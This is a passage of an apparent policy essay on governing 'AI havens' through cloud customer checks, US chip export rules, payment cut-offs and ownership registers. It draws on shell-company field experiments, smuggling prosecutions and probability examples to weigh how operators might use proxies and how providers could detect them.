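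Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can probably distinguish large-scale training from the everyday running of a model using data they already collect. But these companies cannot tell which data a customer trained on, or which safety tests it ran, without access to the customer's code. Some also sell "confidential computing", which is meant to prevent them from seeing a customer's data. A cloud company could therefore see that a server was running a model around the clock, but not whether the model was answering patients' questions or breaking into computers.

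One example of enforcement is disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. A cloud company could act faster than any regulator, but someone would have to tell it which customer to disconnect, such as investigators who had traced an attack to an internet address.

Even if the law requires checks, cloud companies may not do them carefully. American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Egan and Heim want penalties for cloud companies that break the rules deliberately, and suggest paying whistleblowers. They also hoped that the American register of company owners would expose shell companies, but FinCEN has since exempted domestic companies from it.

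If American companies alone made these checks, customers who valued privacy might move to countries without them, so both papers call for other governments to take part. Egan and Heim propose a FATF-like international body for compute controls that would share information on risks and align standards. They would use diplomacy first, but note that the United States could ultimately enforce the rules by withholding chips.

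### What American law covers now

American law has moved closer to this during 2026, although its main target is China rather than AI havens. It is stricter about who gets chips than about who rents them, and it still lacks the full customer checks that Egan and Heim wanted.

Two presidential orders were meant to create such checks. The first, in January 2021, told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, mainly to combat hacking. The second, in October 2023, added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the second order a year later. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026), two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act in June 2026, but it would only let cloud companies report suspected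 misuse, not require them to.

For years, American export controls generally did not cover rented chips. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (July 2026) explained that a data centre in South-East Asia or the Middle East could generally rent advanced American chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to import them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, did not treat cloud services as exports. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give BIS clear authority over remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote in late July. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

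BIS then found a way to act without waiting for the Senate. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 attaches conditions to the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
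- Compute becomes significant above a threshold roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that work as one system count together.
- The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after its chips have arrived.
- Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have an American parent.

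BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring remote access into line with existing limits on shipments. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is one company suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers, according to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, also reported closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad.

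The 90-day deadline shows how a government can use future chip supplies to influence data centres that already have chips. Washington cannot switch off a chip in Malaysia, but the data centre can drop a tenant at once, and it will probably want more chips next year. If it has to choose between one Chinese customer and all its future American supplies, it may drop the customer. The threat would be much weaker against an owner who had enough chips and did not plan to expand.

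A similar rule could cover AI havens by checking whether a customer had registered in a listed haven, rather than whether its parent company was Chinese. BIS already looks beyond a company's location, and in May 2026 it confirmed that its chip controls apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But a threshold of 760 chips would exempt almost every hidden operator, and a much lower one would make data centres investigate thousands of ordinary customers.

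American export controls have also both tightened and loosened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China with case-by-case review. After the May guidance on subsidiaries, BIS did not make legitimate data centres stop using or servicing chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A haven's government might reasonably expect to bargain its way out of a cut-off, or to outlast the administration that imposed it.

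The new list of five countries includes Brazil but not Argentina, which advertises its lack of AI regulation. That choice makes much more sense as a way to keep chips from China than as a way to discourage permissive AI laws. Argentina may even attract projects that would otherwise have gone to Brazil.

### When a developer withdraws its model

A developer that hosts its own model can see what customers ask the model to do, which a chip maker or cloud company normally cannot. The developer can refuse a single request, close an account or block a whole country. An autonomous system that relies on that model stops working when it loses access, unless its operator has arranged to switch to another model.

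The US government has already shown that it can force a developer to act. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Any business that depended on one of them went without it for 19 days, a period in which a chip ban would have affected almost no one.

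This order is useful evidence of how quickly governments can restrict a hosted model, although it was addressed to one American company about its own products and had nothing to do with havens. Governments have less control over weights that a customer can download. The November rule also formally removed the export category that the January 2025 rule had created for model weights.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list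 takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

Under that draft, Beijing could stop a Chinese developer from installing a restricted model in a haven's data centre. An operator there could still send requests to a model hosted in China, or run an already published one. Published models matter more for a haven because nobody can withdraw them.

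### Payment firms

Banks and card companies could refuse to handle payments between a haven and foreign cloud companies. They see who is paying whom, but a payment of $14,000 to a cloud company looks the same whether the customer is running a shop's website or an autonomous system, so they would need someone else to identify the customers or countries to block.

A refusal to process payments takes effect when the next bill is due, so a customer who has paid a year in advance has a year to find an alternative. Some providers also accept cryptocurrency. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in an unhosted wallet. The provider usually has to pay for electricity in ordinary money, so an exchange or bank may eventually handle the funds. By then the payment is in the provider's name, and the exchange may know nothing about the customer.

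Payment firms could put more pressure on a hosting haven than on a single operator. A data centre in Patagonia would earn most of its money from abroad, and its owners could not repay a $3 billion investment if foreign customers could not practically pay. FATF's lists would not trigger a payment cutoff by themselves, because they do not deal with AI. Governments would have to impose sanctions or create a separate duty for banks.

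### How compute differs from dollars

A bank needs its correspondent's cooperation for every dollar payment, but a data centre needs its chip supplier mainly when it buys, repairs or expands. Renting compute is more like correspondent banking, because the customer needs the supplier's continuous cooperation. A haven whose companies rent from foreign clouds is therefore easier to cut off than one with its own chips, as long as the cloud companies can identify those customers.

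A small country also cannot create a substitute for the dollar, but it may be able to buy Chinese chips instead of American ones. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project that disclosed its chips, so Chinese suppliers had made little visible progress abroad by late 2024. Chinese companies were also willing to rent American chips in other countries, which suggests that China did not have enough good chips to spare. But Richardson and colleagues note that foreign buyers may adopt substitutes over time, and each American restriction gives them another reason to do so.

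Any lasting ban on chips for a haven would need China to take part. China might agree if the haven sheltered criminals who attacked Chinese companies, but it would be less likely to help if the haven were a friendly government whose main offence was ignoring American rules. If either the United States or China supplied chips to a haven after the other had cut it off, the haven would be under much less pressure than a bank that had lost access to dollars.

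Smaller models that run on a desktop computer reduce the suppliers' power further. Governments could still restrict the services these models use to act, such as email, bank accounts and web hosting, but millions of ordinary people need them too.

For now, the most capable systems need more computing power than a desktop provides, so suppliers may be able to keep the newest models and the largest clusters out of a haven for some time, even as older abilities spread. This would not close the haven, but it would give other countries time to strengthen their defences.

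### Ordinary users in a listed country

A cut-off aimed at a few operators could deprive a whole country of useful services. Suppose a cloud company's profit is 30 percent of what each customer pays, and it then has to spend $300 a year on extra checks for each customer in a listed haven. It would lose money on every customer there who pays less than $1,000 a year.

| Customer | Yearly bill | Profit before extra checks | Profit after extra checks |
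|---|---|---|---|
| A student | $240 | $72 | A loss of $228 |
| A small clinic | $6,000 | $1,800 | $1,500 |
| An operator with one AI server | $175,000 | $52,500 | $52,200 |

The company would do best to drop the student and keep the operator. If it feared a large fine, it might drop all three. Banks have done both in response to money-laundering lists, and the customers who lost their accounts were often migrants or charities.

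Governments could reduce the damage by exempting small accounts, which would protect the student but might encourage an operator to open 50 small accounts instead of one large one. Governments could also restrict new chips and the rental of AI servers while letting people in a listed country keep using models hosted abroad, where developers can watch for misuse. This would have little effect on students and most clinics, but it would badly hurt a local company that wanted to train its own model, even if the company had followed every rule and lobbied its government for better ones.

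## How operators would respond with fake identities and human proxies

A cloud company can refuse customers from a haven only if it knows who they are, so an operator who expects to be refused has good reason to apply in another person's name. Launderers have used this tactic on banks for decades. Researchers who asked thousands of firms for shell companies and bank accounts found that the tactic was still fairly easy. Prosecutors have recently uncovered similar schemes in remote work and the chip trade.

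### False people and real fronts

Suppose a compute provider asks each new customer for a passport and a short live video, and someone applies as Anna Berg, an invented person with a forged passport. The provider may expose the forgery by comparing the passport with the issuing country's records, or its photograph with the face in the video.

Another applicant, Tom, is a student who has agreed to open an account for a stranger in return for $200. His passport is genuine, his face matches it, and he lives at the address he gave. He passes because everything the provider checks is true. He lies only about who will use the account, which a passport does not record.

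Identity theft falls between using a fake identity and using a human proxy. The passport belongs to a real person who knows nothing about the application. Comparing the applicant's face with the passport photo should catch the thief, unless the thief can imitate the owner's face.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, make the same distinction for banks. A professional nominee may be a director of hundreds of companies without knowing what they do or who owns them, so even a thorough check of the nominee's identity reveals nothing about the owner.

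The disadvantage of human proxies for the operator is that the police can question them. A proxy like Tom may know only a nickname and a payment, but even that gives the police a lead, which a fake identity like Anna Berg does not. A proxy would be especially useful to an ownerless system, which has no human name of its own to put on the form.

### Asking for a shell company by email

Some firms sell companies online, usually for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. FATF's rules require these firms to identify the real owner. To test whether they do, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman invented 21 consultants and emailed nearly 3,800 sellers in more than 170 countries and territories, starting in 2010. Each consultant wanted a company in order to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential, and asked which identity documents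 the seller needed. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report what happened to the 7,146 emails:

- 4,365 received no answer.
- 747 received a refusal.
- 1,418 received a request for identification, which in about half of these cases had to be a certified copy.
- 616 received an offer of a company with no identification at all.

About half of the 2,781 replies therefore asked for identification, and 22 percent offered a company without it.

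On average, a customer had to write to about 11 sellers to find one that would provide a company without asking for identification. In the well-known havens, it took more than 25. OECD countries did worse than developing countries, with an average of only about ten compared with 12. American sellers rarely answered, perhaps because many serve only local customers. But of the 660 American replies, 274 offered a company without identification and only 62 asked for any.

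Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, found a similar pattern in a sample of 1,639 sellers. Sellers in havens demanded certified identification in response to 40 percent of plain requests that did not mention the law, compared with 14 percent in OECD countries. The researchers had expected havens to do better because many are small, depend heavily on selling companies and have little power in international politics, so being blacklisted by FATF would hurt them badly. In a later survey, roughly 70 percent of sellers did not know the global standards, but those in havens were more likely to know them.

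This is some of the best evidence that outside pressure changed private firms' behavior as well as the law. It also complicates the case for using the same pressure on AI havens, because a customer whom the Cayman Islands turned away could buy an anonymous company in Delaware.

FATF's ratings poorly predicted how company sellers behaved. A country's rating on finding the owners of companies explained less than 4 percent of the variation in its sellers' behaviour, and its ratings on the duties of banks and company sellers explained almost none.

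Sellers who offered a company by email might have added requirements before completing the sale. In earlier work, however, Sharman had pursued 45 sellers to the last step and formed three companies, in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles, and none of the 45 changed its requirements along the way. Sellers were less likely to follow the rules when the customer offered to pay a premium, according to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary by the researchers.

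In 2020 and 2021 the researchers sent about 5,400 more emails. The share that brought an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share that brought a demand for a certified copy fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The list of sellers had changed, so this is only weak evidence that checks had become worse. But there was no sign of improvement, even though many governments had tightened their laws over the previous ten years.

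### Asking banks for an account

A shell company is much more useful with a bank account. For a second experiment, the researchers set up 12 real companies and used them to approach about 5,000 banks and 7,000 firms that arrange accounts for customers. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that they varied the apparent risk by using companies from Australia and New Zealand, from havens such as the Seychelles, and from countries with a reputation for corruption. They also included a trust and a company in Pakistan to suggest a risk of terrorist financing.

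Under FATF's rules, a bank should check risky customers more closely than safe ones. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, found that banks made little or no distinction. Banks refused requests more often when they came from Pakistan or stressed secrecy, but did not check those customers more closely when they were willing to take them. They also treated a company with $30 million in business much like one with $500,000. The researchers attribute this to banks following fixed routines whoever the customer is. The 116 scholars they surveyed beforehand had expected banks to respond strongly to risk.

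The result in the 2021 paper that matters most for human proxies is that about a third of the replies asking for identity documents did not specify that they had to be the real owner's. A bank that sent such a reply might have accepted the passport of an employee or a nominee.

More than three-quarters of the emails to banks got no answer. Most of these banks probably just don't answer strangers, since about 75 percent had also ignored a harmless test question, but some may have been quietly screening out suspicious customers. The experiment measured what banks said they would require, so a later check might still have stopped some accounts. Compute providers have much less practice at checking customers than banks do, and usually no supervisor inspects how they do it, so they would probably do no better.

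### FATF's ownership rules and the American retreat

In 2003, FATF first required governments to be able to trace the owners of companies. At the time of the first experiment, its rules required banks to identify the people behind companies that held accounts, and required lawyers, estate agents, casinos and company sellers to do the same for their own customers. Governments had to be able to get accurate and timely information about who owned any company. By Allred and colleagues' count, 70 percent of the 162 countries that FATF had rated on the rule for lawyers and other non-bank businesses were non-compliant, and only six of 160 fully complied with the rule on government access to ownership information.

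FATF rewrote the rules in 2012 and tightened them again in 2022, when it told countries to get ownership information from several sources, including a public authority or an equally effective alternative. By then, Britain and the European Union had set up registers of owners, but the early ones were unreliable because nobody had to prove what they entered. For example, Findley and colleagues found that the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose residence was given as Heaven.

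In March 2024, soon after American companies had to start reporting their owners, FATF raised the country's rating for company ownership from non-compliant to largely compliant, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). FinCEN exempted domestic companies a year later. Under the final rule, foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not the Americans who helped them register, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

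The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the change "a victory for common sense and American small businesses". Millions of honest owners did have to fill in a form, and a criminal could have lied on it. But prosecutors could have charged him for lying, and even a proxy's name gives investigators a lead.

*Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks had hoped to use the register to check what customers told them. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found in May 2026 that the Treasury had not decided how to fill the gap. Individual states are unlikely to fill it soon. According to GAO, most American jurisdictions do not ask who owns a company when it is formed or afterwards. An operator could therefore rent compute through an American company without telling any company register who owned it.

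### Deepfakes, remote workers and smuggled chips

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or speech made with AI, mainly help people who use false or stolen identities. In November 2024, FinCEN warned that banks had reported more suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly in identity documents. Hong Kong's police described a group that used eight stolen identity cards in 2023 to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts. The group's deepfakes fooled facial recognition at least 20 times. In published tests, AI systems have also passed some online checks meant to confirm that a user is human. Banks can count only the deepfakes they notice, so it is hard to know how often deepfakes succeed.

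North Korea's government sends skilled workers to take remote computing jobs under stolen identities, and willing local helpers make them appear to live in the employer's country. In July 2025 an American court sentenced a helper in Arizona to eight and a half years in prison. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 Americans' identities, affected 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. That averages about $55,000 per company, which would look like an ordinary salary.

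The year before, a United Nations panel had estimated that such workers earned North Korea between $250 million and $600 million a year. North Korea is on FATF's black list and under heavy sanctions, yet its workers still got onto the payrolls of American companies. An employer who knows a worker only through a screen is in much the same position as a cloud company with a new customer. The case also shows the weakness of proxies, since an American court could reach the helper but not the workers.

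Chip smugglers usually use a company as their front. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four American prosecutions filed between November 2025 and October 2026. They charged 11 people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. Front companies bought the hardware legally from American suppliers, and middlemen in South-East Asia then sent it on to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* covers five such prosecutions and also describes companies that appeared legitimate.

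Insiders can help too. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, with illegally selling servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The case involves 130 servers, which would hold 1,040 chips at eight chips each. Trager and colleagues would require a data centre to have a licence at about that number. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a more open route, which a CBS News investigation found. Chinese-owned companies based in the United States bought advanced chips, and some then leased or sold them to firms in South-East Asia.

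Estimates of the total are very rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 each, the $974 million in the four American cases would buy about 32,000 chips. If the middle estimate is right, prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smuggling is happening, according to PBS News.

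An operator who rents a server through a front company has no equipment to smuggle, so the provider's customer checks matter more.

### Ten accounts and one kind of check

Suppose a check catches 20 percent of human proxies, and an operator opens ten accounts through ten different people. If the results are independent, the chance that all ten pass is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. For 50 accounts, it is about one in 70,000.

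However, the results are unlikely to be independent. One operator will probably recruit similar people and give them similar stories, and several providers may buy the same identity check from one firm. At the extreme, either every account passes or every account fails, so the chance that all of them pass is 80 percent, however many there are.

A mixture of operators is more realistic. Suppose 70 percent recruit real people with genuine passports, whom the check never catches, and the other 30 percent use forgeries, of which the check catches two-thirds. If both kinds of operator open the same number of accounts each, the check still catches 20 percent of accounts on average.

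| Accounts opened | All pass, independent results | All pass, mixture of operators | All pass, identical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 70% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 70% | 80% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 70% | 80% |

When some operators forge identities and others recruit real people, the check almost always catches a forger who opens ten accounts but never catches an operator who uses ten willing students. A provider that knew only the average detection rate of 20 percent might expect to find at least one bad account in any large group, and would be wrong about most operators.

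Many operators need only one account. Even if a check catches 90 percent of proxies, an operator who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one account, assuming the results are independent.

### False alarms

A stricter check can also flag many honest customers, because most customers are honest. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, of whom one in 1,000 is a front. If its check catches 90 percent of the fronts and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag 900 fronts and 9,990 honest customers.

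The check flags 900 of the 1,000 fronts and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest customers, so only about one in 12 flagged customers is a front. If fronts were ten times rarer, the share would be about one in 112.

The company could investigate every flagged customer. At an hour each, the 10,890 cases would take six employees about a year, which a large company could afford. A second check that was equally accurate, and whose mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, would leave 810 fronts and about 100 honest customers flagged, so nearly nine out of ten would be fronts. But a company that saves money by closing every flagged account will mostly punish honest people, as banks have done when they dropped charities and money-transfer firms.

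### Making the signer liable

Governments could make the person who signs for an account or company answer for what it does. This would exploit the main weakness of using a proxy, which is that the proxy is a real person whom the police can find. It should work best on lawyers and professional nominees, who have money and a licence to lose, so a lawyer who signs for 140 companies would want to know a lot more about them.

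Fines would be less effective against proxies with little money. Suppose an operator pays a recruit $1,000, and the recruit faces a 5 percent chance of a $50,000 fine. The expected fine is $2,500, so the recruit should refuse. But if the recruit owns only $5,000, a court can collect no more than that, and the expected loss falls to $250. Prison is a stronger threat, but operators can recruit in countries that won't extradite, or recruit people who don't understand what they are signing.

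Making signers liable would reduce their privacy very little, because their names are already on the form. It could still keep people out of ordinary business, since few would want to be a director of a small company if any misuse of its cloud account could bankrupt them. Limiting liability to people who knew about the misuse, or ignored obvious signs of it, would reduce this harm but make cases harder to prove. If an AI company has no staff, the person to hold liable would be a human representative like the one Argentina's draft law requires for DAOs.

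### Registers that somebody checks

Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025. This should remove entries like Mr Christ, but Tom would pass the check. A verified register is still useful against proxies because it can show how many companies each person fronts for. Investigators would have reason to visit a student who owns 60 consultancies, though owning one would be unremarkable.

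Compute providers could search the register before accepting a company, much as American banks had hoped to do. But a register in one country would cover only companies formed there, and the experiments suggest that customers can easily buy a company in another country. A provider could refuse companies from countries without a verified register. Today that would probably rule out most American companies.

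Open registers also expose people who have done nothing wrong. In 2022, the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that gave the public access to ownership registers, because it interfered too much with privacy. Limiting access to police, tax offices, banks and compute providers would protect owners better, but journalists, who have exposed many hidden owners, would then need special permission.

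### Watching what the account does

A proxy can pass the checks at sign-up, but the way the operator then uses the account can still raise suspicion. If Tom says he needs a server for coursework and then spends $14,000 a month on AI chips, the provider has a reason to ask questions, even though his passport is genuine. The oldest of the American smuggling cases involved a company in Tampa that looked like a property business, which would have little use for restricted AI chips.

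This is probably the most useful measure against willing proxies, because it doesn't depend on who they are. It works much less well if the proxy's cover story fits the use. For example, a small software company that rents one AI server around the clock would not stand out.

A provider could learn more by reading customers' code and data, but that would be a serious invasion of privacy. Hospitals, law firms and companies with trade secrets would have good reason to leave. Billing records reveal much less and already exist, so they are a better place to start. Some honest customers will also look odd, such as a researcher whose usage jumps before a deadline. Providers should normally ask for an explanation before cutting anyone off, but they should immediately cut off a server that is attacking other computers.

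### Sharing alerts between providers

An operator who loses an account at one cloud company can apply to another that doesn't know about the loss. If the companies warned each other, opening many accounts would become riskier. In the example of ten accounts with independent results, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one company catches a proxy. Its alert could help the others find the remaining nine if, say, the same source pays for all of them.

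In the mixture of operators, that chance is only 30 percent, because providers with the same blind spot have no information to share about the operators they all miss. Sharing would therefore work better if some providers concentrated on checking documents and others on checking payments or use.

Shared alerts also make each mistake more harmful. If the cloud company in the example passed on every flag, as many as 9,990 honest customers could lose access to every provider at once, without knowing why. Providers could share only the cases they had investigated, tell the customer, allow an appeal and delete the alert after a fixed time. These safeguards would slow the system, and a fast operator could use the delay to move elsewhere.

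### Credentials that prove someone is human

A proof-of-personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a real person, and a different person from every other holder, without revealing the holder's name. *Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, proposes that governments or other trusted organisations could issue them, for example after a meeting in person. A service could then limit each person to one account. An operator could not open accounts for invented people like Anna Berg, and would need 50 real people to open 50 accounts.

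Those people could still lend or sell their credentials. At $200 each, 50 credentials would cost $10,000, less than 6 percent of the cost of renting one AI server for a year. The credentials would therefore do more to stop cheap, large-scale abuse, such as thousands of fake social media accounts, than to stop an operator who can afford a server.

Anonymous credentials could protect privacy better than a passport check, because the service would not learn who the customer was. But this makes them a poor substitute for know-your-customer (KYC) checks, whose purpose is to give investigators a name. A provider could accept a credential alone for small accounts and ask for a name only when a customer wants a lot of compute.

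Some people could not easily get a credential. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Having several issuers would help them and prevent any one government from deciding who counts as a person online. But someone who got credentials from three issuers could open three accounts.
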